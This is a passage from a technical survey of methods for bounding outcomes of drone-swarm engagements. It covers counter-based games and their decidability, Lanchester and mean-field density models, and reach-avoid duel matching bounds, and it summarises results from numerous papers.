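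A VASS can't make this test by itself, but two opponents can make it together. Suppose Blue operates the machine and claims that a counter is at zero. Red can accept the claim or challenge it by trying to lower the counter. If the counter is above zero, the challenge succeeds, which proves the claim false and wins Red the game. If it is at zero, the challenge fails. Blue therefore has to operate the machine correctly, and who wins depends on whether the machine halts. Something similar could happen in a battle if Blue acts as though no attackers are behind the ridge, and Red proves otherwise by sending one.

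The game becomes decidable if only one side can change the counters. Bertrand and colleagues report that Jurdziński, Lazić and Schmitz showed that doubly exponential time is enough. If only Blue's moves change the counters, extra units never hurt Blue, because Blue keeps all its old moves and Red gains no new ones. A finite list of the smallest winning forces therefore describes every position Blue can win. The backward search for broadcast swarms always stops for the same reason.

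Brázdil and colleagues found another decidable case, in which both sides can change the counters but Red wins as soon as any counter reaches zero. For example, each counter might be the number of interceptors in one sector, and the site might fall if any sector empties. Blue may call in reinforcements of any size. Extra interceptors still never hurt Blue, and the algorithm finds all the smallest forces that can hold the site. With two sectors, these might include 1 and 10 interceptors, 2 and 9, 3 and 8, and 12 and 1.

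The algorithm takes polynomial time with one counter. With two, the bound on its running time is exponential, and each further counter adds another exponential. This game can't use counters for the attackers, because Red would then win whenever Blue destroyed the last attacker in some local state. The model therefore has to either fix the number of attackers or leave it out.

### Other restrictions that make the problem decidable

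If Blue's policy is fixed, Blue has no choices left and there is no game to solve. As long as the policy never depends on a counter being zero, checking whether more than q attackers can reach the site is a Petri net coverability problem, which is decidable.

If the size of Blue's force is fixed, its units don't need counters. In the second reading of population control, Blue is a single commander and Red has any number of attackers. The attackers don't communicate, and they affect each other only through their responses to Blue's actions. Bertrand and colleagues note that the problem would be undecidable if the attackers could also broadcast messages to one another.

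A time limit makes the problem finite. Suppose a battle lasts 1,200 steps and each step changes each counter by at most one. A counter that starts at 1,200 can't reach zero before the battle ends, so the model can treat all larger numbers as 1,200. But with four local states on each side, there are still 1,201^8, or about 4 × 10^24, combinations of counts. A program that visits 100,000 per second would need more than a trillion years to visit them all.

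*Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) allows any number of units on both sides, but its model keeps no record of the numbers between rounds, so they affect only the current round. Its example is a fortress with three entry points. Each day, both commanders distribute their soldiers among the entry points without seeing exactly how the other has distributed theirs. The fortress falls if all three entry points fail on the same night. An entry point with enough defenders holds against any number of attackers. With fewer, it fails if the attackers outnumber the defenders or if the number of defenders is below some minimum.

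Suppose the three entry points need 20, 30 and 40 defenders to hold against any number of attackers. Then 20 defenders can protect the fortress forever by staying at the first entry point. A large enough army can outnumber 19 defenders at every entry point. De Masellis and Goranko's logic can express claims such as "for every number of attackers, there is a number of defenders who can hold the fortress forever". Their algorithm translates these claims into Presburger arithmetic, a decidable theory of whole numbers that has addition but no multiplication of variables.

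They also show that if 20 defenders have a policy that works for each number of attackers, then a single policy works for all numbers. There are only finitely many ways to assign 20 defenders to entry points, so at least one policy must work against arbitrarily large numbers of attackers. A policy that works against one number of attackers also works against any smaller number, so that policy works against them all.

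This model is decidable because it has only two states, "held" and "captured". Soldiers have no local states, so they never die or use up ammunition.

### How closely these games match a battle

Each of the decidable games lacks something important about a battle between two swarms. The last column describes VASS games without any restrictions.

| | Cannon | Population control | Fortress | VASS games |
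|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces of unlimited size | Red | One side | Both | Both |
| Losses carry over to later rounds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Several Blue units can act differently | No, there is only one | No, all get the same order | Yes | Yes |
| Decidable | Yes, if interleaved and local | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the VASS games leave out the added difficulty of hidden information, because both players see all the counters.

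Bertrand and colleagues point out that their model is not entirely realistic, because it allows all the units to make the same choice every time. That objection is reasonable for yeast cells but matters less for attackers, since a Red commander can easily make them all do the same thing.

For the defended site, the most useful approach is probably to fix Blue's policy and the number of interceptors, and let the number of attackers vary. If 50 interceptors are available but some may fail to launch, an analyst could run a separate check for each number of interceptors m from 1 to 50. Each check would cover every number of attackers n.

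Limited ammunition rules out a constant q for every n, which restricts what these checks can prove. Felli and colleagues' formulas can't express a bound that grows with n, and their paper leaves constraints on group sizes to future work.

An analyst could instead check that no attacker reaches the site while any interceptor still has a round left. This condition is local, because it involves only one attacker and one interceptor, but a proof of it would apply to raids of any size. It is very demanding, though, since a large enough group of attackers arriving at once would violate it, just as two attackers at waypoint B can get past the cannon.

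## Treating each force as a density instead of a list of units

Exact counts become unmanageable as forces grow, and if both forces can have any size, no algorithm can decide every game defined on those counts. A density model instead records the fraction of each force in each state. For example, "20% of Blue is waiting and 50% is pursuing" can describe 50 drones or 50,000, so the model doesn't grow with the number of drones. But it is exact only for an infinite force. To apply it to a real force, an analyst needs a bound on how far that force can deviate from the model.

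### Lanchester's equations

The oldest density model of combat still in common use comes from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it during the First World War. Let B and R be the numbers of surviving Blue and Red units. Each Blue unit destroys b Red units per minute on average, and each Red unit destroys r Blue units:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

It follows that bB² − rR² never changes during the battle. Suppose 50 Blue drones meet 40 Red ones with equal weapons. Then B² − R² is always 2,500 − 1,600 = 900, so Blue has √900 = 30 drones left when Red has none. If Red attacks in two waves of 20 instead, Blue is left with √1,700, or about 41 drones. Because the numbers are squared, doubling a force helps it as much as making each unit's fire four times as effective.

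The density model predicts the winner better as the forces get larger. Its equations give the same result every time, but real hits are partly random. If every drone scores hits at random at the same average rate, five Blue drones lose to four Red ones in about 28% of battles, 50 lose to 40 in about 3%, and 500 lose to 400 in fewer than one in a million.

Lanchester's drones make no choices, however, so the equations can't give a worst-case result.

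### A game between two large teams

Guan and colleagues model a game in which both sides make decisions. The game runs for a fixed number of steps, T, and every unit is always in one of k local states. Blue's empirical distribution, μ, lists the fraction of Blue's units in each state, and ν does the same for Red. If Blue has 50 interceptors, with 10 waiting, 25 pursuing, 10 returning and 5 destroyed, then μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1). Destroyed units still count toward the total, so the fractions always add up to 1.

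At each step, every unit observes its own local state and the two distributions, μ and ν, and picks an action with probabilities set by its policy. Units on the same team may follow different policies. The probability that a unit then moves to a given local state depends on its present state, its action, μ, ν, and Blue's share of all the units, w = m/(m + n), but not on which units are nearby.

The two distributions also determine a score at each step, which Blue wants to be high and Red wants to be low. The most that Blue can guarantee is the max-min value:

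max over β, min over ρ, of the expected total score

Here β and ρ are the policies of the whole Blue and Red teams, and Blue again commits first.

Guan and colleagues illustrate the rules with two Blue and two Red units on a map of two nodes. Both Blue units start at node 1, while Red has one unit at each node. Blue's score is the fraction of its units at node 2. A Blue unit that tries to leave node 1 succeeds with probability

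½ × (1 + wμ₁ − (1 − w)ν₁)

where μ₁ and ν₁ are the fractions of Blue and Red at node 1. With w = ½, μ₁ = 1 and ν₁ = ½, the probability is 0.625. If both Blue units try to move, neither arrives in 14% of cases, one arrives in 47%, and both arrive in 39%. Blue's expected score is 0.625. With both Red units at node 1 it would have been 0.5, and with both at node 2 it would have been 0.75, so Red influences the result through its positions alone.

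In an infinite team, exactly 62.5% of the units would arrive. A team of two can't produce that fraction, but with 2,000 units on each side in the same proportions, the share that arrives would usually be within two percentage points of it.

### Replacing each team with one coordinator

Solving this game exactly is infeasible for large teams, because planning for several units with private information is NEXP-complete even without an opponent. Guan and colleagues therefore solve a simpler game, in which both teams are infinite and all units on a team follow the same policy. The random outcomes of individual units then average out, so the current distributions and the two policies completely determine the next distributions.

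The simpler game has only two players, a Blue coordinator and a Red one. At each step, both look at μ and ν, and each issues a table that gives the probability of every action in every local state. Write π for Blue's table, σ for Red's, s for the score, and μ′ and ν′ for the distributions that result. The coordinators' game has the value

Vₜ(μ, ν) = sₜ(μ, ν) + max over π, min over σ, of Vₜ₊₁(μ′, ν′)

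A program computes it by backward induction from the final score. The coordinators exist only in the calculation. All interceptors see the same two distributions, so each one can look up the current table for itself.

The result depends on which side chooses first. In a two-step version of the two-node game, where Blue has 60% of the units, Blue can guarantee an expected 52.98% of its units at node 2 if it must choose before Red at each step, but can get 53.84% if Red must choose first. A worst-case claim must be based on the lower figure.

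Since the distributions are continuous, the program computes the values on a grid. Guan and colleagues divided each team's range into 500 intervals, which gives about 250,000 pairs of distributions for two local states. With four local states, equally fine grids have about 4.4 × 10^14 pairs. A coarser grid with steps of 1/50 has 5.5 × 10^8 pairs, the same number as the combinations of counts for 50 drones against 50, so the density model saves nothing at that size. For 10,000 drones on each side, the same coarse grid may still be good enough, while exact counting would need 2.8 × 10^22 combinations.

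### What the theorem guarantees

Let β* be the policy that Blue's coordinator finds for infinite teams. Guan and colleagues prove that when m real Blue units use β* against n real Red units,

best guaranteed value − C/√min(m, n) ≤ worst-case result of β* ≤ best guaranteed value

from every starting position. The best guaranteed value is the max-min value of the real game, in which the units on each team may use different policies. The constant C doesn't depend on m or n. So even if Red's units all behave differently in order to exploit β*, they can push Blue's expected result at most C/√min(m, n) below the best that any Blue policy could guarantee. The proof gives a similar bound relative to the value V₀, which the program has computed, so the analyst gets a number as well as a comparison.

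Giving its units different policies doesn't help Red much, because a large team's distribution depends almost entirely on the average of those policies. Suppose four of ten attackers behind a ridge always go left and six always go right. The expected distribution is the same if all ten instead go left with probability 0.4 and right otherwise. Red's coordinator can issue that averaged policy, so the calculation already covers nearly the same attack.

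The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- All units on a team are interchangeable, and each has finitely many local states and actions.
- The battle lasts a fixed number of steps.
- Transition probabilities and scores are Lipschitz, which means that they change by at most a constant times the change in the distributions.
- Every unit on both sides knows both distributions exactly.
- Units have no memory, and chance affects each of them independently.

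The last assumption rules out a jammer or a gust of wind that affects a whole force at once, because such effects don't average out across units. The theorem also assumes that each Red unit acts only on its own state and the two distributions, so it covers fewer opponents than a proof against an all-seeing Red commander would.

Each calculation also covers only one ratio of Blue to Red. If Red sends twice as many drones against the same defenders, w changes and the program has to solve a new game. A single calculation therefore can't establish the force claim for every n, however large the forces are.

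### How large the forces must be

The distance between two distributions is the smallest fraction of units that would have to change state to turn one into the other. After one step, Guan and colleagues show, the expected distance between the real Blue distribution and the predicted one is at most

(k/2) × √(1/m)

| Local states | Units | Error bound | As a number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 0.28 | 14 |
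| 4 | 1,000 | 0.063 | 63 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

As the force grows, the error shrinks as a fraction of the force but increases as a number of units. If each unit has 2,401 local states, like the interceptor in the earlier example, the bound for 10,000 units is 12, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 1.

Another lemma in the same paper, applied to the whole team at once, gives the sharper bound ½ × √(k/m). For four local states, this halves the errors in the table. For the interceptor with 2,401 local states, it reduces the number of drones needed for an error of 0.02 from 3.6 billion to 1.5 million.

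These figures cover a single step. An error at one step affects everything that follows, and Guan and colleagues' proof allows it to grow by a constant factor of at least 2 at each later step. Suppose the factor is exactly 2, each side has 10,000 units with four local states, and the score is the fraction of attackers stopped by the end. Their formulas then bound the total error by 0.04 for a one-step battle, 0.12 for two steps, 0.28 for three, 0.6 for four and 1.24 for five. A fraction can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound is useless for battles of five or more steps. Each extra step requires about four times as many units to keep the same bound, so no real force is large enough for a battle of 1,200 steps.

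The method of proof causes some of this growth. If units never influenced one another, an error in a distribution could not grow, but the formula would still double it. In a close battle, some of the growth is real. Under Lanchester's equations, 50 drones and 50 equal opponents wipe each other out, but adding one drone to one side leaves that side with about ten survivors.

Giving every unit in a small force the same policy can make the force much less effective. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, Blue blocks Red's units best when about 71% (1/√2) of its own units stay at node 1. With three Blue units, each stays with probability 0.71 under the computed policy, and a Red unit gets across with probability 52%. Ordering two particular units to stay and the third to leave cuts this to 1.6%. With 50 Blue units, the probability under the computed policy falls to about 4%.

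### Averages, single battles and single attackers

Even a tight version of the theorem would bound only an expected score. An average leak of 1% of 1,000 attackers could mean that ten get through in every battle, or that none get through in 99 battles and all 1,000 do in the hundredth.

A low enough average limits how often bad battles happen. By Markov's inequality, if at most 0.1% of the attackers get through on average, then more than 10% get through in at most 1% of battles. This is a force claim with hit probabilities, where q is a tenth of n. The analyst has to add the theorem's error to the computed average before applying the inequality, and in battles of more than a few steps that error is usually far too large for the bound to be useful.

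A density model can't prove that no attacker gets through. In a force of 1,000 attackers with four local states, one attacker has a mass of 0.001 but the one-step error is 0.063, so the bound can't be used to tell a perfect defence from one that lets 63 attackers in.

Changing the score to give Blue 1 point if no attacker arrives and 0 otherwise doesn't solve this. That score jumps as soon as the mass at the site is above zero, so it isn't Lipschitz. Guan and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong, in which Blue scores 1 only if exactly 1/√3 of its units are in a given state. The density model gives a value of 1, because an infinite team can reach that fraction. The true value for every real force is 0, because 1/√3 is irrational and no finite team can match it exactly.

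A score that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the first attacker arrives would be Lipschitz, but with a constant of n. If Blue has at least as many units as Red, the error is of order 1/√n, and multiplying it by this constant gives a bound of order √n, which gets worse as the raid grows.

### Policies learned by teams of 100

*Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) extends the theory to policies that come from finite teams. It proves the same 1/√min(m, n) guarantee for a Blue policy that solves the finite game exactly, provided all units on a team are restricted to act alike. It also states that if a pair of such policies is within some margin of optimal for one team size, it stays within that margin for larger teams in the same ratio.

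The method approximates a solution to the game by training neural networks with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error in simulation. The network that estimates future scores takes only the two distributions as input, so its size doesn't depend on the number of units. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a known value of −1/3, the trained teams scored −0.331.

In their battlefield tests, 100 Blue agents try to reach target cells on a grid and 100 Red agents try to stop them. The more one side outnumbers the other in a cell, the more likely it is to knock out the other side's agents there. On an 8 × 8 grid, the Blue team learned to feint towards one target and then switch to another, although all its agents used the same policy.

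Jeloka and colleagues also trained Red teams by five methods. Their Blue team scored between 83 and 86 against four of these teams, but only 76 against the Red team trained by their own method. A stronger Red team might lower the score further, so these tests don't establish a worst case. The theorem about exact solutions doesn't establish one either, because training isn't guaranteed to have found an exact solution.

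They also drop the assumption that every agent knows both distributions. Each agent sees only nearby cells and exchanges estimates with its neighbours. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the expected change in score is at most Kε plus a term of order 1/√min(m, n), for some constant K. This bound compares the same two learned policies with and without exact information. It doesn't cover a Red team that changes its policy to exploit Blue's poor estimates.

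### Planning around losses

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) tracks each drone's position but represents its survival as a probability. The attackers follow a fixed rule, flying towards a high-value unit while keeping their spacing and swerving away from defenders. An optimiser plans the defenders' paths to maximise the probability that the high-value unit survives. Drones on both sides shoot, more effectively at short range.

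An exact plan would have to account for every possible pattern of losses, because each pattern changes how the remaining drones move. Walton and colleagues compare three approximations. The uncoupled model lets a drone influence the others' movements at full strength even when it has almost certainly been shot down. The weighted model multiplies each drone's influence by its survival probability. The threshold model removes a drone once that probability falls to 50%.

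In the uncoupled model, the optimiser's plans use what Walton and colleagues call ghost herding, in which defenders that are almost certainly destroyed still drive the attackers away. The researchers tested the plans for 200 defenders against 2,066 attackers in 200 random simulations that removed destroyed drones. The weighted and threshold models came close to the simulated results, but the uncoupled model greatly overestimated the high-value unit's chances of survival.

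They then varied the number of defenders from 1 to 70 against 50 attackers and recorded the smallest number at which each model predicted almost no risk to the high-value unit.

| Model | Attackers' weapons reach 10% further | Defenders' weapons reach 10% further |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 21 | 21 |
| Weighted | 52 | 37 |
| Threshold | 65 | 30 |

The threshold model is more conservative than the weighted one in one case and less conservative in the other. A proof needs an approximation that errs in a known direction, such as an over-approximation, and neither model provides one.

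The predicted risk also drops sharply, from nearly 1 to nearly 0, as the number of defenders passes the critical value. This steep drop implies a large Lipschitz constant, so a density guarantee would be weakest at the force sizes where a planner most needs it.

Walton and colleagues assume that Blue knows or can estimate the attackers' tactics. Their defenders protect the high-value unit partly by herding, which works only because the attackers swerve. Red could defeat the herding by programming its drones to fly straight on.

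### Sizes at which the outcome changes

In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) look for formulas that predict such critical sizes. They ran more than two million simulations of three kinds of mission, one of which is a battle. In the battle, a Red swarm flies towards a high-value unit while avoiding the defenders, and the defending Blue swarm flies towards the centre of the Red swarm. Every drone shoots at its nearest enemy. For each combination of drone numbers, rates of fire and weapon ranges, they averaged the results from five random starting positions.

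The fraction of attackers that survive always falls from 1 to 0 along a similar curve as the number of defenders m increases. The position of the drop depends on what Clark and colleagues call the effective number of attackers:

n_eff ≈ 5e^(−1.8d) × n × f^0.6

Here d is the range of Blue's weapons divided by the range of Red's, and f is Red's rate of fire divided by Blue's. The formula holds when d is at least about 0.6. Lanchester's equations imply a similar law for an even battle, with an exponent of 0.5 on f instead of 0.6.

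Clark and colleagues conclude that Blue wins with about 2 × n_eff defenders. They describe a planner who faces 50 attackers and can buy one of two types of defender. One fires twice as fast as the attackers but has two-thirds of their range, and the other matches them in both respects. By the formula, Blue needs about 99 of the fast-firing type or 83 of the long-range type. However, if the logarithm in their fitted curve is natural, a fifth of the attackers still survive against that many defenders, so a site that must stop every attacker would need more.

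The formula breaks down when the defenders' range falls below a critical value, where the effective number of attackers jumps by a factor of ten or more. Clark and colleagues think this jump is probably related to the distance at which attackers start to avoid defenders. The rules for individual drones give no reason to expect it, since the effectiveness of the weapons changes smoothly with distance.

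In another of their missions, attackers scatter in random directions and a central algorithm assigns defenders to chase them. This mission has a different kind of break point. As the number of attackers grows, the time needed per attacker falls and then levels off. The number of attackers at which it levels off grows as m^1.5, where m is the number of defenders, so doubling the defenders raises it by a factor of about 2.8.

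All these formulas describe averages for particular rules of behaviour, and Clark and colleagues don't present them as universal laws. One of their sample battles, with 40 equally armed drones on each side, shows how much the rules matter. Lanchester's equations would give a draw, but the Red drones swerve around the Blue ones, which have to turn and chase them, and Red destroys the whole Blue swarm and the high-value unit.

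## Breaking the battle into one-against-one duels

Density models can't show whether a single attacker gets through. Another simplification keeps the individual drones but considers them only in pairs, one interceptor against one attacker. The analyst works out which interceptors are certain to stop which attackers, then combines the results into a bound for the whole force.

*Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (Chen, Zhou and Tomlin, 2016) applies this method to reach-avoid games, in which attackers try to reach a target before defenders capture them. A defender captures an attacker by coming within a fixed distance of it, called the capture radius. As in the duel claim for the defended site, a defender also wins if it keeps the attacker away from the target forever.

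### Who wins a duel

If both drones fly at constant speed in open space and can turn instantly, simple geometry determines who wins the duel. Suppose an interceptor is 300 metres from an attacker, flies twice as fast, and has to touch the attacker to stop it. The points that the attacker can reach first form a disc with a radius of 200 metres, centred 100 metres beyond the attacker on the side away from the interceptor. If the disc overlaps the site, the attacker wins by flying straight to the overlap. Otherwise the interceptor wins by always flying towards the point of the disc nearest to the site. Yan, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Matching-Based Capture Strategies for 3D Heterogeneous Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, prove that if the site has a flat boundary, this strategy stops the region that the attacker can reach first from getting any closer to the site, whatever the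 attacker does.

Because obstacles complicate the geometry, Chen and colleagues solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation backwards from the end of the duel, which gives the winner for every pair of starting positions. Each drone's position in the plane has two coordinates, so the duel has four dimensions. A laptop took about 30 minutes to solve the equation on a grid with 45 points per dimension, or 4.1 million points. All their drones had the same top speed, so this one calculation covered every pair of drones. A battle of four against four has 16 dimensions, and an equally fine grid would have about 2.8 × 10^26 points.

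Momentum makes even a single duel hard to solve. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025) studies a nine-dimensional drone duel, for which the same grid would have 7.6 × 10^14 points. The paper splits the duel into a horizontal game and a vertical game, each small enough to solve, and gives conditions under which the defender is certain to win the original duel.

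### From duels to a bound on the force

In a graph of the duels, each drone is a dot, and a line joins each interceptor to every attacker it is certain to stop. A matching is a set of lines that share no dots, so it pairs each drone with at most one opponent. If the largest matching has p lines, at most n − p of the n attackers reach the site.

To prove this, let each matched interceptor follow its winning duel strategy against its own attacker. The strategy works whatever that attacker does, and the method assumes that no other drone can interfere, so no matched attacker reaches the site. No two lines share an attacker, so the p lines account for p different attackers, and at most n − p can get through.

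Here is an example with three interceptors and three attackers:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor A | Wins | Wins | Loses |
| Interceptor B | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Interceptor C | Loses | Wins | Wins |

If A chases attacker 1 and C chases attacker 3, B has no attacker left that it can stop, and attacker 2 gets through. A matching algorithm improves on this by looking for a chain of swaps. B can take over attacker 1, which frees A to chase attacker 2. Now p = 3, so no attacker gets through. When no chain of swaps adds another pair, the matching is as large as possible.

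Suppose instead that attacker 3 starts so close to the site that C can't stop it either. Then p = 2, and one attacker may get through. In general, define the shortfall of a group of attackers as the number of attackers in it minus the number of interceptors that can stop at least one of them. Then n − p is the largest shortfall of any group. Here that group is attacker 3 alone. A planner can use such groups to decide where to put more interceptors.

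Finding a largest matching takes polynomial time. For 50 interceptors and 50 attackers, a program looks up the results of 2,500 duels and then finds the matching almost instantly. The bound holds in the worst case, even if the attackers see everything and follow a common plan.

The bound applies to one set of starting positions, whereas the force claim covers all permitted ones, so the analyst needs the smallest value that p takes over all of them. This is easy if an interceptor wins the duel from every permitted pair of starting positions. Every interceptor then has a line to every attacker, p is the smaller of m and n, and the force claim holds with

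q(m, n) = max(0, n − m)

Solving one duel therefore proves the force claim for every m and n. The method avoids state explosion and undecidability because its model leaves out all interaction between different pairs.

Interceptors can also recompute the matching during the battle. Chen and colleagues show that p never falls as long as every matched interceptor follows a winning strategy, and that it can rise if attackers make mistakes. In one four-against-four simulation, p rose from three to four.

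They also describe a faster method, in which the interceptor defends a line that separates the attacker from the site. With 937 candidate lines, it took about a minute of preparation and half a minute for each attacker. With 30 lines, both steps took under five seconds in total and found more than 95% of the starting positions that the larger set found. The method can miss duels that an interceptor would win, so its upper bound on the number of attackers that get through is valid but may be higher than the full calculation's. In another four-against-four example, the faster method's bound was one attacker, while the full calculation's was zero.

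### When two or three defenders take one attacker

Two interceptors can sometimes stop an attacker that neither could stop alone. Suppose they stand 100 metres apart on a long, straight fence, and an attacker with the same speed is 60 metres out, opposite the midpoint. The attacker can beat the left interceptor to a point 70 metres to that interceptor's right, because the attacker is only about 63 metres from it. By symmetry, it can also beat the right interceptor. If both interceptors move towards each other, one of them will be directly opposite the attacker by the time they meet. They have then moved at most 50 metres, so the attacker is still at least ten metres from the fence. From then on, that interceptor can block the attacker by copying its sideways movements. The plain matching bound still counts one attacker as getting through, because it only considers what each interceptor can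 do alone.

A force of m interceptors has 2^m − 1 possible teams, but most of them don't need to be considered. In *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers* (2019), Yan, Shi and Zhong study a flat area with a straight target line and interceptors that are faster than the attackers. They prove that if any team can stop an attacker, two of its members can. For 50 interceptors, this reduces the number of teams from about 10^15 to 1,275. In three dimensions, Yan, Duan and colleagues show that three members are always enough, which gives 20,875 teams.

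Assigning teams is harder than assigning individuals, because no interceptor can be on two teams. Yan and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment in three dimensions is NP-hard. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that assigns single interceptors first, then pairs, then trios. Its assignment always stops at least a third as many attackers as the best one, or half as many if the best one has no trios. If the best assignment stops 30 attackers, the algorithm's may stop only ten, so the resulting bound is still valid but may be too high by 20.

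### Defending a perimeter

In perimeter defence, the defenders can move only along the edge of the site. Shishika, Paulos and Kumar (2019), in *Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games*, show that each side's best result can then sometimes be calculated exactly. They assume that the defenders outnumber the attackers, are at least as fast, and can each make only one capture.

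The calculation starts with what Red can guarantee. For example, five attackers might each be able to reach the midpoint of the stretch of perimeter between two defenders before either of those two. If only three other defenders stand on that stretch, they can stop at most three attackers, so at least two get through. Red can add these surpluses across separate groups of attackers.

Blue's algorithm sends pairs of defenders to close in on an attacker from both sides, as on the fence. It guarantees that no more attackers get through than Red's calculation predicts, so the two bounds match and neither side can do better. The proof requires that, once Blue ignores the attackers it can't stop, no stretch needs its two end defenders to catch more than one surplus attacker.

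In one example with six defenders and five attackers, plain matching allows one attacker through, but the defenders can actually stop all five. To do so, one defender has to help catch two attackers in turn, each time with a different partner. Shishika and colleagues also compared the bounds for 40 defenders and 39 attackers, using 10,000 random starting positions for each starting distance. At one distance, their bound was typically about 20 attackers, and the plain matching bound was up to about 15 higher.

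Finding the attackers that Blue can't stop takes time proportional to the fifth power of the force size, so doubling both forces multiplies the time by 32. Blue has to do this only once, before the battle. The time to update the assignments during the battle grew more slowly than the square of the force size. An earlier method that searched exhaustively for the best combination of pairs sometimes failed to finish with 30 or more attackers.

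Some defences work only when the defenders act as a group. *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder* (Otte and Groß, 2026) studies slow defenders against one fast attacker, where each defender protects only a small region around itself. The attacker can outrun any single defender and cross somewhere else, so the matching bound is useless even if there are enough defenders to protect the whole perimeter.

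### If Red can shoot or jam interceptors

The matching bound can be false if interceptors are vulnerable. Suppose interceptor A is matched with attacker 1 and interceptor B with attacker 2, and both interceptors would win their duels. The bound on the number of attackers that get through is then zero. But if attacker 2 carries a jammer, it can disable A before being caught by B, and attacker 1 gets through. Adding the jammer to the duel between B and attacker 2 doesn't fix the bound, because the jammer disables A, which isn't in that duel. Yan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the number of interceptors stays constant.

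A limit on Red's weapons gives a weaker bound. If Red can disable at most d interceptors, it can break at most d pairs, so at most n − p + d attackers get through. With 50 attackers, all matched, and five single-use jammers, the bound is five. If every attacker carries a jammer, the bound is n.

### If an interceptor stops more or fewer than one attacker

The bound is loose when an interceptor can make several captures. For example, if two attackers arrive ten minutes apart along the same route, one interceptor with two rounds may stop both, but the bound still counts one as getting through. The analyst can't fix this by counting every duel an interceptor would win, because chasing one attacker may leave the interceptor too far from the next.

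*Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games* (Hu, Bui and Chen, 2023) directly solves the game of two attackers against one defender to find when the defender can stop both. This game has six dimensions, and adding a fourth drone would make it intractable. An integer program then assigns each defender up to two attackers, so four defenders can stop up to eight attackers instead of four. Solving the integer program can take exponential time in the worst case.

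The bound is false if interceptors sometimes miss. A single matched pair has a bound of zero, but one miss lets the attacker through. A probabilistic version may still hold. Suppose 50 pairs are matched, each interceptor is guaranteed one shot, and each shot independently hits with probability 90%. On average, at most five attackers get through, and the probability that more than ten do is about 0.9%. This proves a force claim for 50 against 50 with a 1% failure probability, as long as Red can't influence the hit rate.

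### If interceptors don't know every position

Missing or late information can also make the bound false. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers defenders that see the other drones' positions only after a fixed delay. The best each defender can do is fly to where the attacker was at that earlier time. If the attacker flies at 20 metres per second and the delay is half a second, the attacker is already ten metres further on. An interceptor with a capture radius of five metres may never catch it, even if the duel calculation without the delay predicts a capture.

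The remedy is to recalculate the duels and then match as before. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula in which a delay has the same effect on the attacker's region as shortening the capture radius by the distance the interceptor flies during the delay. For an interceptor that flies at 30 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds shortens the radius by six metres. The formula applies only if the original radius is larger than the distance the attacker covers during the delay. In their example with three defenders and three attackers, two defenders together catch one attacker, the third defender catches another, and the last attacker gets through.

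Interceptors may also misjudge how fast an attacker can fly, a problem that *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) addresses. An attacker could fly slowly at first to appear harmless. The bound is safe only if the duel calculation uses the highest speed the opponent model allows.

Even small disagreements about positions can let an attacker through. Suppose interceptors A and B can each stop either of two attackers, so there are two largest matchings. If their sensors give slightly different positions and they have no radio link, A may choose one matching and B the other, and both may chase attacker 1. Attacker 2 then gets through, even though the bound is zero. *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Agent Perimeter Defense* (2023) notes that many earlier studies of perimeter defence assume every player knows the state of every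 other, and trains neural networks to defend without this knowledge.

In *Competing Swarms of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shishika, Sherman and Paley, 2017), guardians can see only attackers within a limited range. The attackers choose when and from which direction to arrive, but they always fly straight towards the centre without reacting to the guardians. The results are capture probabilities for these attackers, so they don't provide a worst-case bound.

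### If interceptors get in each other's way

In Chen and colleagues' model, no drone's movement affects any other's, so two interceptors could fly through the same point at the same moment. Suppose two real interceptors would each catch their attacker with no time to spare, but their paths cross. If one slows down to avoid a collision, its attacker gets through, even though the bound is zero. Giving each interceptor its own corridor, as part of a contract between units, prevents this, but the duel calculation must then keep each interceptor inside its corridor.

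The choice between equally large matchings also matters. Vijay (2026), in *Geometric Coherence via Weighted Matching for 3D Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games*, found that a plain matching algorithm may send interceptors back and forth across the battlefield. Vijay's version picks, among the largest matchings it finds, one that catches attackers as far from the goal as possible. In 15 scenarios designed to provoke criss-crossing, each with three interceptors and ten attackers, the plain algorithm repeatedly ran out of time, while the new one finished 13. Attackers stood still until an interceptor was assigned to them, so running out of time did not mean that they got through.

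In harder tests, unassigned attackers flew straight to the goal, and the average number of captures rose from 3.20 to 3.91. Both averages are above three because each interceptor could make several captures. The matching bound at the start allows at most three captures for three interceptors, so it was loose here. Vijay treats drones as points, so the results don't include the effect of avoiding collisions.

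### If attackers help each other

Coordination alone doesn't make the bound false, because each matched interceptor's strategy works against every path its attacker could fly, including any path a common plan would choose. Coordination can still help Red do as well as the bound allows. In the perimeter example, the two surplus attackers get through because all five approach the same stretch together.

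The bound can be false if attackers physically protect each other. Suppose again that two interceptors are each certain to win against their own attacker. Attacker 2 gives up its attack and flies into interceptor A, destroying both drones. Attacker 1 then reaches the site, although the bound is zero. The duel between A and attacker 1 doesn't account for this, because it leaves out attacker 2. The number of attackers that get through is still limited if each can destroy at most one interceptor this way and is always destroyed in doing so. With 50 matched pairs and no other attackers, at most 25 get through, because each collision removes one attacker and frees at most one other.

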